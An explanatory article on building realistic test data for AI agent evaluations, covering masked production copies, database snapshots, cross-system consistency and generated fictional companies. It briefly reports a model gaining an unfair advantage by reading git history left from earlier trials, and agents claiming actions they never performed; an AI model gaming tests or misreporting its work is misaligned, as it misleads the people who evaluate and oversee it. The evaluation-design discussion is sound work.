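# Realistic Test Data for AI Agents Without Exposing Production Records

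## What a test of an AI agent needs from its data

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as database queries, and acting on the results. Companies use agents to look up accounts, answer complaints and change orders. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) lists Airbnb, Amazon and the Brazilian bank Nubank among the companies that have put agents into customer service. Engineers want to see how an agent behaves before it touches production, the live systems and records an organisation runs on. They need test data that behaves like the real records, because those are usually confidential and easy to damage. Much of the disagreement about testing agents is over what to use in place of those records.

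### How a test runs

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the basic terms. A task is one test, with its inputs and success criteria. Each attempt at the task is a trial, and the transcript is the full record of a trial, including every tool call. The outcome is the state of the environment when the trial ends, where "environment" means the systems, data and tools the agent can reach during the test. A grader is the program, model or person that scores the result.

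In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) formally define a task in Thinkingbox, a test bed for business agents that they built at Microsoft and several universities. A task is x = (b₀, g, T, U, C), where b₀ is the starting state of the company's systems, g is the user's goal, T is a set of tools, U is a simulated user and C is a set of hidden checks. The test software loads b₀, passes the user's opening request to the agent and runs the tools the agent calls. A second language model plays the user, answering the agent's questions and holding back certain facts until the agent asks for them. At the end, each check returns 1 or 0 and the software multiplies the results, so a single failed check fails the trial.

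An agent that handles refunds for an online shop might use three systems: a customer database with names, addresses and orders, a billing system with charges and refunds, and a support desk with tickets and past messages. A customer writes that one of the two lamps she ordered arrived broken, and she wants her money back. The lamps cost $40 each, she used a $10 voucher on the order, and the shop refunds damaged goods for 30 days after delivery. The agent has to find the right customer and order, check the delivery date, work out that she paid $35 for the broken lamp, make sure nobody has refunded it already, issue the refund and close the ticket.

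A grader can score a $35 refund task from the agent's final answer, which should tell the customer that the money is on its way. Or it can score the final state, which should show one new $35 refund against the correct order, a closed ticket and no other changes. The two scores can differ considerably. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), by researchers at Salesforce, tested agents on 555 customer relationship management (CRM) tasks. In one trial, an agent checked out the same $15.50 purchase twice. Its reply, its tool calls and their order all passed, and the duplicate was caught only because the customer's loyalty balance was 310 points instead of 155. For the four systems compared, grading the reply alone overstated the success rate by 10.5 to 11 percentage points.

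*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a set of retail and airline service tasks, already graded agents by final state. Its software compared the database at the end of a conversation with a stored goal state and searched the agent's replies for required figures, and a trial had to pass both checks.

Some of an agent's tools only read data, such as the one that looks up the lamp order, and others write it, such as the one that issues the refund. The retail part of Thinkingbox gives the agent 17 read tools and 16 write tools. Trials that only read can share one copy of the order table, but once the agent writes, each trial needs its own copy. The grader then has to look for collateral change, meaning any change the task did not call for, such as a refund to another customer with the same surname. This check is not enough by itself, since an agent can avoid all damage by doing very little.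 On tasks with explicit prohibitions, the systems that Banerjee and colleagues tested respected the prohibitions in 91.2% of trials but completed the whole task correctly in only 66.8%.

### Five needs

**Realistic values.** *Exploring Differences Between Tabular Enterprise Data and Public Benchmarks* (Kim, Schambach and colleagues, 2026) compared 557 prediction tasks from inside the business-software company SAP with 276 public ones. The company tables held far more text and codes, repeated their values more often and had more lopsided categories. Missing values were seldom left blank and might be recorded as "00000000". If the lamp's delivery date looks like that, the agent must recognise that the date is unknown before applying the 30-day rule. A demonstration shop where every date is present doesn't test this. Model rankings also changed, and some models that lead on public data did worse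 on SAP's tables than an untuned Random Forest, a much older method. These models predict one column of a table from the others, so the finding applies to agents only by analogy, but it is a reason to distrust rankings from tidy data.

Test data must be consistent across systems, as if someone had read them all at the same moment. For example, a lamp order in the customer database has to match a charge in the billing system and a ticket at the support desk. If the billing copy dates from Monday and the support copy from Wednesday, the agent may find a message thanking the shop for a refund that is missing from the billing system. If the agent sensibly stops to ask, the grader fails it.

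Consistency can also break in less obvious ways. *The Era by Eon Benchmark* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) generates a fictional company in which each account keeps one identity across the CRM, the support desk and the recorded calls. But an early question linked calls to contacts through an internal identifier that the call system does not show its users, so no agent could have reached the stored answer, even though it was correct. The team caught the fault by re-reading each fact through the agent's own tools. When a language model makes up the tool responses, records also need to stay consistent within a single conversation. Alcobaça and colleagues ask that a record queried twice not change unless an action has changed it.

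A test needs a known correct answer, or answer key, to compare with the agent's work. For the lamp the key is $35, but someone first has to decide that the voucher is split evenly across the order and that the 30 days run from delivery. Yao and colleagues wrote each customer's instructions so that the shop's policy allowed only one final state of the database. They then ran every retail task more than 40 times and checked the ones the agent rarely or never completed for remaining ambiguity. A faulty key can greatly distort a score. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, where the grader rejected "96.12" because the key was "96.124991…", and that the score rose to 95% after fixes to the grading and tasks and a less restrictive set-up.

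Answer keys also go out of date. In Microsoft's *Design synthetic test datasets for multi-agent evaluation*, a training unit about a fictional chocolate shop, a quarterly review finds 23 test cases that need correcting. Eight still assume a 30-day return window after the shop has moved to 45 days, so an agent that followed the current policy would fail them.

Even a correct answer key can be too easy to satisfy. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent returning empty responses passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks. Some of those tasks ask for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the correct final state is an unchanged database. The same happens when a customer asks the refund agent for a refund on day 40, which the rules also forbid. The key for that request must also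 cover what the agent tells the customer, because the billing system ends in the same state whether the agent explains its refusal or says nothing.

**Every run needs the same starting state.** If one trial refunds the lamp and the data isn't reset, the next trial starts with the order already refunded, and an agent that correctly declines to refund it again is marked as failing. Thinkingbox therefore resets the task to b₀ before every attempt, and no two attempts share database rows.

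An agent's behaviour varies from run to run, so each task needs repeated trials. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k do. If a task succeeds in c of n trials, Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k as C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of all possible groups of k trials in which every trial succeeded, and average this over the tasks. A refund agent that handles the lamp case correctly in 15 of 20 trials has a pass^3 of about 40%. Li and colleagues ran each of their 507 tasks 20 times. The model Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once on 89.35% of the tasks and every time on only 10.93%. Such figures mean little if changes that one trial makes to the data carry over into another.

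**Tests must not harm real people or systems.** A test refund in the live billing system moves real money. Salesforce's *Trust Your Agents*, a training page for administrators, warns that agent tests can modify CRM data and tells administrators to run them only in a sandbox, a separate test environment. Testing can also harm customers without changing any data, if it exposes their names, addresses and complaints to testers who have no legitimate reason to read them.

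### Where the needs conflict

Real records have realistic values, including odd codes, but they don't meet several of the other needs. They are confidential, they change from hour to hour, and they come without an answer key. The shop's log of past refunds isn't a reliable answer key because it records what an employee did, which may have been a mistake or a favour to a loyal customer. Someone who knows the policy would have to review the cases one at a time to determine the correct answers.

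Hand-built demonstration data contains no real customers, resets instantly and comes with answers that its makers worked out themselves, but there is little of it. The retail world in Thinkingbox has 86 rows spread over 22 tables. An agent seldom has to choose between two people of the same name in a shop with only a handful of customers. τ-bench is larger, with 500 customers and 1,000 orders, but its designers deliberately chose the simplest database layouts and policies they could, because simple rules make it easier to guarantee a single correct outcome. Gruenbaum and colleagues complain that the sandboxes software vendors supply also contain little data, and have no history or answer key.

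Meeting one need tends to make another harder to meet. Masking, which replaces or removes identifying values in a copy of real records, protects customers but may also remove the irregularities that made the copy useful. Salesforce's *eVerse*, a page about a tool that generates CRM data, says that masked data loses complexity and volume and so may make an agent look better than it is. This is plausible, but Salesforce is promoting its own generator and gives no measurement of the effect. Gruenbaum and colleagues make their fictional company read-only, which stops an agent from altering the records behind the answer key. Under that rule, a test could check whether the refund agent works out the $35 but not whether it pays the refund.

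### Two kinds of leakage

Privacy leakage is the exposure of information about real people or organisations through test data or test logs. The logs matter as much as the tables, because a transcript of the refund agent working on real records contains whatever the agent looked up. Answer leakage happens when test data lets an agent find the answer without doing the task. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the git history (the log of past changes to a project's files) from earlier trials. The refund agent would have the same advantage if an earlier trial had left a "refunded $35" note on the ticket.

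Test data can expose real customers without giving away the answer, and the reverse is also possible. An invented shop has no real customers to expose but can still contain the leftover note. A fresh copy of the real shop may contain no hint of the answer but expose every customer in it. The two problems need separate fixes, since masking a customer's name leaves the note in place.

### Three positions

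Advocates of copying mask real records and save them as a snapshot, a copy of the data at one moment. Chen, Wenz and colleagues (2024) built *BEAVER*, a test of database questions, on three anonymised private data warehouses because they consider public databases too tidy. Salesforce recommends sandboxes that replicate production so that companies can test on real data.

Advocates of synthetic data build a whole fictional company from records that a program makes up, and they derive the answer key from the same records. Gruenbaum and colleagues favor this approach, as does the team behind the Salesforce generator. They argue that customer data is off limits for testing and that neither masked copies nor vendor sandboxes are an adequate substitute.

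Some researchers test models by replaying real sessions. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take past conversations with OpenAI's models, remove identifying details, cut each one off at a user's message and have a new model write the next reply. They argue that hand-made tests are too narrow, unrepresentative and easy for a model to recognise as tests. Where an agent needs live systems, they use a tool simulator, a language model that makes up the response to each tool call.

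Nubank's method uses simulated tools, as the replay group does, but it also simulates the customers. Salesforce's method belongs partly to each of the other two groups.

The positions differ on four questions. The first is whether test results carry over to real use, so that an agent that handles the lamp correctly in testing also does so for actual customers. Chen and colleagues' position has some support here, since methods built on GPT-5.2 answered 10.8% of the questions in their test correctly, while the older GPT-4o gets more than 80% on a popular public benchmark. Their questions are also longer and more complex, so untidy data explains only part of the gap. The second question is whether the people in the records stay protected, which matters most for copies and replays because both start from real customers' records. The third is whether the data gives away the answers. The fourth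 is whether an agent's writes can be contained, so that the refund agent can issue a refund during the test without money reaching anyone's bank account.

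## Using masked, frozen copies of real records

Advocates of copying argue that production records contain errors, odd histories and rare combinations that nobody thinks to invent. A customer of the lamp shop may have two accounts, a surname that changed last year and a voucher from an order she later cancelled. Someone designing test data would probably not invent her, but a full copy of the shop's records includes her.

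Much of the evidence comes from text-to-SQL tests, in which a model turns a question such as "How many lamps did we refund in May?" into a query in SQL, the standard database language. The model only reads data in these tests, so they are relevant to how the refund agent looks up information but not to how it issues refunds.

### How much of the difficulty lies in the data

*Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (Li, Hui and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIRD, the public benchmark on which GPT-4o scores above 80%. It has 12,751 questions over 95 databases, and some of the stored values are awkward, such as salaries stored as text with "US$" and commas that a query has to remove before it can take an average. About 70% of the questions depend on what a stored value means, such as the code "C" for a basketball player at centre. GPT-4 answered 54.89% of the questions correctly with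 written notes that supplied this knowledge and 34.88% without them, while people fell from 92.96% with the notes to 72.37% without them. The scores are three years old, but the model and the people both lost about 20 points, which suggests that skill at writing SQL could not make up for not knowing the data.

*Spider 2.0* (Lei, Chen et al., 2024) contains 632 tasks on databases from industrial software such as Google Analytics and Salesforce. The databases average more than 700 columns each. An agent built on o1-preview, a strong model at the time, solved 21.3% of the tasks, whereas the best systems reached 91.2% on the original Spider benchmark. Lei and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to huge table layouts, differences between SQL dialects and the need to consult long documentation, and less to dirty values. This supports copying a company's real table layout, which a tester could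 fill with invented rows without exposing any customer.

BEAVER tests models on questions about three private data warehouses. One question asks about rooms in the "Stata building", and the model has to discover that the building's code is 32 and that the column FCLT_ROOM_KEY matches another called MEET_PLACE. Chen and colleagues gave the model the correct answers to five sub-steps, four about the data, such as which tables and columns to use, and one about how to break up the question. Accuracy rose from 10.8% to 30.1%. Missing knowledge of the data therefore accounts for a good share of the failures, but the model still got most questions wrong when it had that knowledge.

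Companies that build agents report similar trouble. Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, studied six of them over about two months. Questions often spanned several database systems that wrote the same identifier differently, so a book might be "bid_123" in one and "bref_123" in another. Some answers were buried in free text. Because the companies' data was proprietary, the researchers introduced the same faults into open datasets, for example by rewriting contract amounts as "1.5M" in one row and "one million five hundred thousand dollars" in another. The best agent they tested answered 57% of the questions. Their method also weakens the case for copying, because a team that has studied real systems can reproduce the faults without using customer records, though only the faults that someone noticed.

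None of these four studies put the same questions to both a real database and an invented version of it, so they do not measure how much realism a copy adds. Vendors are more confident that copies help. *Why you need real-world data to evaluate your AI agents* (2025) is a blog post from Upsun, a hosting company that sells copies of production environments. It cites GAIA, a test on which people scored 92% and a leading model about 15%. GAIA consists of general assistant questions and does not compare copied data with any other kind, so it is not evidence for copying.

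### How one database gives a consistent copy

A database keeps changing while someone copies it. If an export reads the customer table at 10:00 and the order table at 10:03, the copy can include an order from a customer who signed up at 10:01 but no record of that customer.

PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, avoids this with multi-version concurrency control (MVCC). A transaction is a group of changes that the database applies together or not at all. When a transaction updates a row, PostgreSQL writes a new version of the row and leaves the old one in place for a time. Each version carries the number of the transaction that created it and, once it is out of date, the number of the transaction that replaced or deleted it. Rogov, Luzanov and colleagues, in *MVCC Snapshots*, a course unit from the company Postgres Professional, explain how a reader uses these numbers. For an export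 of the lamp shop's orders, the steps are:

1. Transaction 90 recorded the lamp order as "delivered" last week.
2. The export begins at 10:00. Transactions 101 and 104 are still running, and the last to finish was number 105. PostgreSQL notes three things: the lowest running number (101), the number after the last finished one (106), and the list of running transactions (101 and 104). These three items are the snapshot.
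3. Transaction 104 changes the order to "refunded" and finishes at 10:01. The database now holds both versions of the row.
4. The export reaches the row at 10:02. Transaction 90 is below 101 and finished, so its version counts. Transaction 104 is on the list, so its change does not count, even though it has finished by now. The export reads "delivered".
5. A new order arrives in transaction 107. That number is above the upper limit, so the export skips the order.

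The snapshot is therefore a rule about which row versions to read, so PostgreSQL can create one without copying the data. As PostgreSQL's *Introduction* to concurrency control explains, readers and writers do not block each other, so the shop can keep taking orders during the export. However, the database cannot remove old row versions while a long export still needs them.

In PostgreSQL, the transaction isolation level determines how long a snapshot lasts. Under Read Committed, PostgreSQL takes a new snapshot for every statement, so a custom script that copies tables one after another captures each at a different moment. Under Repeatable Read, it keeps the same snapshot until the transaction ends. PostgreSQL's standard export tool, *pg_dump*, produces a consistent copy while the database is in use, and its connections share one snapshot when it copies several tables in parallel.

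Test data copied with pg_dump can come from only one database at a time, and a snapshot can only capture the present. PostgreSQL does not record when each transaction finished, so a snapshot taken at 10:05 cannot show the database as it was at 10:00, even if all the old row versions are still there.

### Copying several systems

Suppose a tester copies the shop's customer database, which holds the orders, at 10:00 and the billing system at 10:05. A customer places an order at 10:02 and the shop refunds it at 10:04. Each copy is consistent on its own, but the billing copy contains a refund for an order that is missing from the database copy.

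The tester then asks the agent to confirm that this customer got her money back. The agent finds a refund with no matching order and passes the case to a person. The answer key, taken from the live records, is "yes, refunded", so the grader marks the agent wrong because of a fault in the test environment. A shop that takes 12 orders a minute takes about 60 orders during the five-minute gap.

Pardon, Pautasso and Zimmermann, in *Consistent Disaster Recovery for Microservices*, study this problem in backups of applications made up of many small services, each with its own database. They call a reference to a missing record a broken link. If the tester copies billing before the customer database, the result is what they call orphan state, where the 10:02 order exists but nothing in billing refers to it. This is harder to notice than a broken link because each system looks normal on its own.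 An agent would reasonably conclude that the customer never paid.

*Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) gives a condition for copies of different systems to be consistent with each other. When one system sends messages to another, the number it had sent when it was copied must be at least the number the other had received when it was copied, since a message can't be received before it is sent. Suppose the customer database had sent billing 4,210 orders when it was copied at 10:00, and billing had received 4,270 when it was copied at 10:05. These copies are inconsistent because the billing copy includes 60 more orders than the customer database had sent by the time of its own copy. Copies that meet the condition are called a consistent cut. Together they need not match the state of the systems at any single instant, as long as the systems could have passed through that state.

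When n is larger than m, the difference is the number of messages still in transit, and the copy has to include those messages. Reversing the order of copying gives n = 4,270 and m = 4,210. Unless the tester saves the 60 messages in transit, the copy shows 60 orders that billing has not charged. Reversing the order also fails if billing sends messages back, such as refund notices, because the customer database may have received notices that the older billing copy does not show as sent.

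Chandy and Lamport's procedure uses a special message called a marker. The customer database records its state at 10:00 and immediately sends a marker to billing, ahead of any further orders. When billing receives the marker, it records its state before it reads anything else. The 10:02 order travels behind the marker, so it can't appear in billing's copy. If billing had already recorded its state when the marker arrived, it saves the orders it received between that recording and the marker as messages in transit. The method assumes that messages arrive in the order they were sent and that none are lost.

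Few test teams can use markers directly, because every system has to handle them and a shop can't reprogram a support desk that it rents. Pardon and colleagues discuss simpler measures, such as stopping all changes while the copying runs. This guarantees consistency, but the shop can't take new orders until the slowest system finishes copying. They argue that nobody can back up such a set of services while keeping them both consistent and fully available.

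The tester can also give every copy the same cut-off time by rolling each one back to the time of the oldest, in this case 10:00. The order and its refund then both disappear. Pardon and colleagues consider this unacceptable for many live businesses because it loses data, but a test copy can easily do without five minutes of orders. The rollback needs a history of changes, because deleting rows dated after 10:00 would not restore the earlier value of a row that someone overwrote at 10:03. The cut-off can also separate an order from its charge, for example if an order from 9:59:59 reached billing at 10:00:01. A tester can avoid such cases by writing tasks only about customers whose records did not change in the hour around the cut-off.

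*Microservice Disaster Crash Recovery* (2020) proposes recovering some of the lost changes from data that other services have cached. For example, if billing keeps a short summary of every order, a tester could use that summary to rebuild the 10:02 order in the customer copy. Whichever method a team chooses, before any agent sees the data it should run a program that follows every reference between the copies and lists the broken ones.

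### Taking part of the data

A full copy may be too large to store or to reset between trials, and it exposes every customer's data, so testers often take a subset. Sampling rows at random from each table does not work, because most of the sampled charges would belong to orders outside the sample.

The usual way to copy a subset of records starts from a list of customers, perhaps 500 of them. The tester adds every record that refers to these customers, including their orders, charges, refunds and tickets, and then everything those records refer to, such as products and vouchers. The tester should stop there, because adding every other order for those products would bring in the customers who placed them, then everything else those customers bought, and soon most of the shop's records. The pg_dump tool does not select records this way, because its options select whole tables. It also has an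 option that switches off reference checks while data loads, so a tester who uses it can load a subset full of broken references without seeing an error.

All the systems need the same list of customers. If the systems write customer numbers differently, as in the companies that Ma and colleagues studied, the subsetting program has to match the numbers or it will drop charges and tickets without warning.

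Subsetting also removes some of the difficult cases that make real records worth copying. If two customers share a name, a random 5% sample of customers includes both only once in 400 times (0.05 × 0.05), so the agent usually won't have to choose between them. A tester can prevent this by searching the full data for shared names and adding those customers to the subset. Totals change as well, so the correct answer to "How many lamps did we sell in May?" has to be calculated from the subset.

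### Giving people false names

Masking has to keep records linked. If Maria Keller becomes Joan Whitlock in the customer database and Ann Price in billing, the agent cannot tell that they are the same person. Deterministic masking solves this by always producing the same false value from the same input. A simple version is

false name = list[H(k, x) mod N]

where x is the original value, k is a secret key, N is the number of names on the list and H is a hash function, which turns its input into a number that looks random but is always the same for that input. Every system that uses the same key and list turns x into the same name. The key has to stay secret, because anyone who has it can test which real customer is behind a false name.

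If x is the customer's name, two customers called Maria Keller both become Joan Whitlock, and the agent still has to tell them apart. But if the billing system lists one of them as "M. Keller", she gets an unrelated name there. If x is a customer number that all the systems share, both spellings become Joan Whitlock. This keeps her records linked but removes a mismatch that the agent will meet in production. The two Maria Kellers also get different names. The length of the list affects how many customers share a name. With 50,000 customers and 10,000 false names, about five customers share each one, far more than in a typical shop.

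Masking a name column is fairly easy compared with the rest of the record:

- **Free text.** A support note may say that Maria's neighbour signed for the lamp. If the account now belongs to Joan Whitlock, the agent may think the note is on the wrong ticket. Deleting all notes would avoid this, but it may also delete the customer's description of the damage.
- **Addresses.** A random street with the original postcode usually gives an address that does not exist, and a delivery tool may reject it. Changing the postcode as well can change the delivery charge or the tax, and with it the correct refund.
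- **Dates.** Moving all of one customer's dates by the same number of days preserves the 21 days between her delivery and her complaint. But moving an order from 20 May to 25 April puts it before the start of a voucher that was valid only in May. If billing uses a different shift from the customer database, a refund can come before its order.
- **Checksums.** The last digit of a payment card number is a check on the other digits. A random replacement passes this check one time in ten, so a billing tool that validates cards will refuse nine out of ten masked cards. The masking program has to recalculate the digit.

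Companies that sell masking tools promise to avoid these problems. Help Net Security's *Synthesized builds Test Data Agent to validate AI agents with production-like data* reports that Synthesized, a test-data company, says its tool will mask records or take subsets of them while preserving references, statistics and business rules across connected systems. The tool is still in development, and the announcement includes no test results. Even if a masked copy works, its records may still identify people, and the law may treat it as personal data.

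### An agent test on patient records

Hospitals have long removed identifying details from records for research, and some of the most developed agent tests on copied data come from medicine. *MedAgentBench* (2025) has 300 tasks written by clinicians, in an environment with 100 patient profiles and more than 700,000 records. Most of the tasks take a single step, such as finding one laboratory value.

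*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) builds its tasks from 100 cases in Stanford's health system. In most of them, a family doctor had asked a specialist for written advice. The patient data came from a research collection that was already de-identified. The researchers then shifted dates, altered demographic details and adjusted clinical values in ways meant to keep their medical meaning, and physicians checked that the altered records still made sense. An agent reads the records and writes prescriptions, referrals and notes through the same kind of interface that commercial record systems use, making 27 tool calls per task on average. Each task runs in its own copy of the record system, and graders check whether the agent created the orders it should have.

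Each task concerns one patient and states its own current date, so the researchers can shift that date along with the patient's history. A shared shop database with thousands of customers has only one current date, so shifting each customer's dates by a different amount would change whether some of them fall within the 30-day refund limit.

Liu and colleagues tested 12 models available in spring 2026. GPT-5.5 did best, completing 46.3% of the tasks in a single attempt, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 31.7%. The best model with downloadable weights reached 18.7%. GPT-5.5 completed 28% of the tasks in all three of its attempts. On average, half of the failed checks concerned clinical reasoning and only 12.4% concerned finding the data. When agents failed to act, the most common reason was that they described the right order in a note but never created it. A refund agent makes the same mistake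 when it tells a customer that the money is on its way without issuing the refund.

Liu and colleagues argue that real records contain combinations of illnesses and irregularities that fully synthetic ones usually lack. This is plausible, but they did not run the same tasks on synthetic patients, so the scores show that the tasks were hard for these models but not how much of the difficulty came from using real records.

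### Stale copies, rare cases and missing answers

Critics object that copies go out of date, a complaint Synthesized makes about companies' test environments in general. Part of the problem is that time passes between copying and testing. If a tester copies the shop's records on 1 March and runs the test on 1 June, every lamp in the copy is past its 30-day limit. Testers can solve this part by setting a fixed date for the test, as Liu and colleagues do. Ma and colleagues do the same with questions that tell the agent to assume that today is 26 October 2022. The agent's tools must report the same date.

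Changes in the business are harder to deal with. As the shop adds products and rewrites its refund policy, a frozen copy gradually stops resembling it. A fresh copy solves this but can invalidate the answer key, as can the daily updates to some tables in Spider 2.0. A company can reasonably keep one frozen copy for comparing versions of its agent and take a new one from time to time to find out what has changed, as long as it rechecks the answers.

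A copy may also contain very few of the cases that matter most. If one refund in 2,000 involves a voucher from a cancelled order, a copy with 10,000 refunds has about five such cases, and repeating the trials does not add more. *SynthCorp* (2026), which describes a generator of fictional companies, adds that frozen copies do not record how the data developed, so developers cannot adjust a test's difficulty or aim it at a particular skill.

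Testers can plant rare cases that the copy lacks. *HealthAgentBench* (2026) uses a program to insert errors by rule into MIMIC-IV, a collection of de-identified hospital records. The errors include impossible body measurements and conflicting demographic details, and the agent has to find and report them. A tester could similarly add a duplicate refund to the shop's billing copy, which would supply both the rare case and its correct answer. But a person has to think of each planted error, so this method gives up part of the original advantage of copies, even though the surrounding records remain real.

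Someone has to work out the correct answers for cases that were already in the data, and in text-to-SQL tests these answers have often been wrong. For BIRD, two people wrote each query independently, and disagreements went to experts. Yet *Understanding the Effects of Noise in Text-to-SQL* (2024) found that errors in the stored queries were common. In *Spider 2.0*, reviewers found errors in 45% of the examples in the first round and 5% in the second, which the team then corrected. Ma and colleagues cite a later audit that found errors in 62.8% of one version of Spider 2.0 and 52.8% of a subset of BIRD.

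Some of these errors arise because a question has more than one right answer. *BenchPress* (2025), on a tool for writing such tests, describes a university data warehouse where several different queries often answer the same question. According to *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* (2026), many Spider 2.0 tasks have valid queries that return different correct results, and the maintainers have had to keep updating the grading.

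Records of past work can still provide a starting point. Chen and colleagues used queries that employees had run and worked with database administrators to write the matching questions. Liu and colleagues started from the specialists' cases and had 11 physicians review the tasks in several rounds, approving or rejecting each change. A shop could also start from its old refunds, though each case would add to the cost.

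Copies are also hard to share. Gruenbaum and colleagues' objection that customer data is off limits is strongest for a software vendor whose agent runs on its clients' systems. It is weaker for an organisation that tests an agent on its own records, as *BenchPress* recommends doing privately before deployment. Even then, outsiders can't check the result. The main evaluation in *Schema-Free Text-to-SQL* (2026) used Amazon's internal data. Because nobody else could reproduce it, the researchers ran another on BEAVER, which is public. BEAVER lacks the query logs that their method learns from, so they had to generate substitutes.

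## Generating a fictional company

Advocates of synthetic data prefer to invent the whole company. The records contain no real customers, so anyone can publish them, and the program that generated them can compute the answer to questions like "How many lamps did we refund in May?" Once developers have tuned an agent to one fictional shop, they can change one number in the program to generate another shop with new customers and answers.

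### Worlds built by hand

People did most of the work on the first fictional companies for testing agents. Yao and colleagues designed τ-bench's tables, tools and policies themselves, had GPT-4 write the program that filled the tables, and then wrote 165 tasks. They checked the tasks repeatedly for ambiguity, but *ReIn* (2026), a study of how agents recover from errors in conversation, reports noisy annotations in the set, and its researchers selected a cleaner subset to use. The hand-written answer keys for BIRD were also noisy.

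In *CRMArena-Pro*, Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write the records of two fictional companies, one selling to businesses and one to consumers. They loaded 29,101 records for the first and 54,569 for the second into working Salesforce accounts, then hired CRM professionals to do a few tasks there. Of these professionals, 66.7% rated the business data realistic or highly realistic, and 62.3% said the same of the consumer data. Few makers of test data have asked professionals to judge how realistic it is.

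Everything in CRMArena-Pro is in one product. TheAgentCompany, as Gruenbaum and colleagues describe it, divides a fictional software firm among four office tools, again with hand-written tasks. To add a system to a hand-built world, someone has to invent its records, match them to the existing ones and recheck the answers. Gruenbaum and colleagues object to the amount of work this takes. They also say that the developers of earlier benchmarks claim realism without measuring it, which is unfair to Huang and colleagues.

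### One company from five settings

*Generating a Consistent Enterprise with Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Zavida and colleagues, 2026) describes a product from Eon, a cloud backup company, that generates whole fictional companies. The user chooses an industry, a size between 10 and 20,000 employees, a business model, the business applications the company runs, and a seed. The seed is a number that fixes every random choice the program makes, so the same five settings always produce the same company, byte for byte.

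The generator uses these settings to build an entity graph, a single data structure that holds every person, customer and event in the company and the links between them. It creates employees first, each with a manager, a hire date and a home country with its own holidays. Some employees have already left, but their names remain on the records they created. The generator then creates customers, followed by the deals, support tickets, recorded calls, chat messages and documents that connect customers to employees. Each record refers only to records that already exist, so a ticket always comes from a contact at one of the company's customers. This prevents the broken links that testers have to look for in copies of several systems.

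The generator deliberately adds flaws, such as duplicate customers, empty fields and inconsistent spellings, to about 3% of records. According to Eon's *Why Era*, a manifest lists each flaw with the original and altered values, so a tester can check whether an agent found the duplicates.

Keeping the company stable while programmers change the generator takes more care. A program's random numbers come in a fixed order, so each value depends on how many numbers the program drew before it. If the generator used one sequence for everything and a programmer gave every employee a middle name, each middle name would use up a number, and every customer name, ticket time and call drawn afterwards would change. Testers could not tell whether an agent's score had changed because of the agent or the company.

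Era therefore has 21 subsystems, covering such things as names, timestamps and support tickets, and each has its own sequence. The sequence for subsystem s starts from

seed ⊕ oₛ

where oₛ is a constant that belongs to the subsystem and ⊕ is an operation that combines two numbers into one. Some values even have a sequence to themselves. The number of calls a salesperson makes, for example, depends only on the seed and on who the salesperson is. With this design, the middle names would appear wherever a record quotes an employee's full name, and nothing else would change.

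The generator also counts every date backwards from a fixed "today", so a tester can rebuild the same shop a year later without any lamp passing its 30-day limit in the meantime.

### Sixty-six products that never exchange data

Agents reach the company through simulators, programs that imitate the interfaces of real products such as Salesforce, Zendesk and Slack. The two 2026 papers on Era's design describe 66 simulators. By October 2026 there were 74, according to *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026).

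Each simulator rebuilds the entire entity graph from the settings, or loads a saved copy, and keeps the part that its product would store. For example, the simulator of Gong, a product for recording calls, stores a sales call with its full transcript. The Salesforce simulator lists the same call as an activity on the customer's account, with the same time and participants. A duplicate customer that a salesperson entered by mistake appears in Salesforce but not in Gong. If the user leaves Gong out of the settings, the graph still contains the calls, but Salesforce lacks the records that Gong would have written there.

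The simulators all use data from one finished company, so none can have older data than another. This avoids the problem of the order placed at 10:02, after one system was copied but before the next.

The imitation is only partial, however. Era's simulator of Amazon's cloud platform, AWS, covers 23 services. Sadon and colleagues report that it supports 868 of the 2,403 operations that Amazon publishes for those services. If an agent calls one of the others, the call fails regardless of the agent's skill. Eon checks its simulators by running test suites that other programmers wrote for the real products, such as the tests for a Python library for Zendesk, and it publishes lists of known differences. The hosted simulators also reject every write.

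### How a program can know the answer

For its simulated products, Era gets questions from templates. A programmer writes each template, pairing the wording of a question with code that answers it. One template asks which salesperson has the highest revenue from won deals. The code runs on any generated company, so nobody has to label the answers for a new one. If two salespeople tie, the program drops the question for that company. Eon keeps 83 ready-made companies with questions and answers, and an automatic job regenerates them and compares every byte with the stored files.

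Companies also have custom databases that don't follow any vendor's layout. For these, someone writes a list of business questions, and a language model designs tables containing the data needed to answer them. Ordinary code then fills the tables without using the model. The customers and employees come from the entity graph, so the new tables are consistent with the simulated products.

Random rows make poor tests because a question may have no matching rows, or an agent may get the right answer by careless work. The program therefore plants rows that match each question, along with near misses that meet every condition except one. For the lamp shop, take the question "How many lamps did we refund in May because they arrived broken?" and suppose the table contains these refunds:

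| Refunds | Number |
|---|---|
| Lamps refunded in May, arrived broken | 12 |
| Lamps refunded in May, wrong colour | 3 |
| Lamps refunded in June, arrived broken | 2 |
| Vases refunded in May, arrived broken | 4 |

The correct answer is 12. An agent that ignores the reason for the refund gets 15, one that ignores the month gets 14, and one that counts all products gets 16. For any counting question, an agent that ignores condition j overcounts by nⱼ, the number of rows that fail only condition j. If nⱼ is zero, the agent can ignore the condition and still get the right answer.

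To catch such questions, Era's developers run a set of deliberately "lazy" solvers on the finished tables. One drops a condition, another reads a single table where the question needs two, and another adds up all the rows without filtering. If a lazy solver gets the exact answer, the program reports the question so the developers can replace it or plant new rows.

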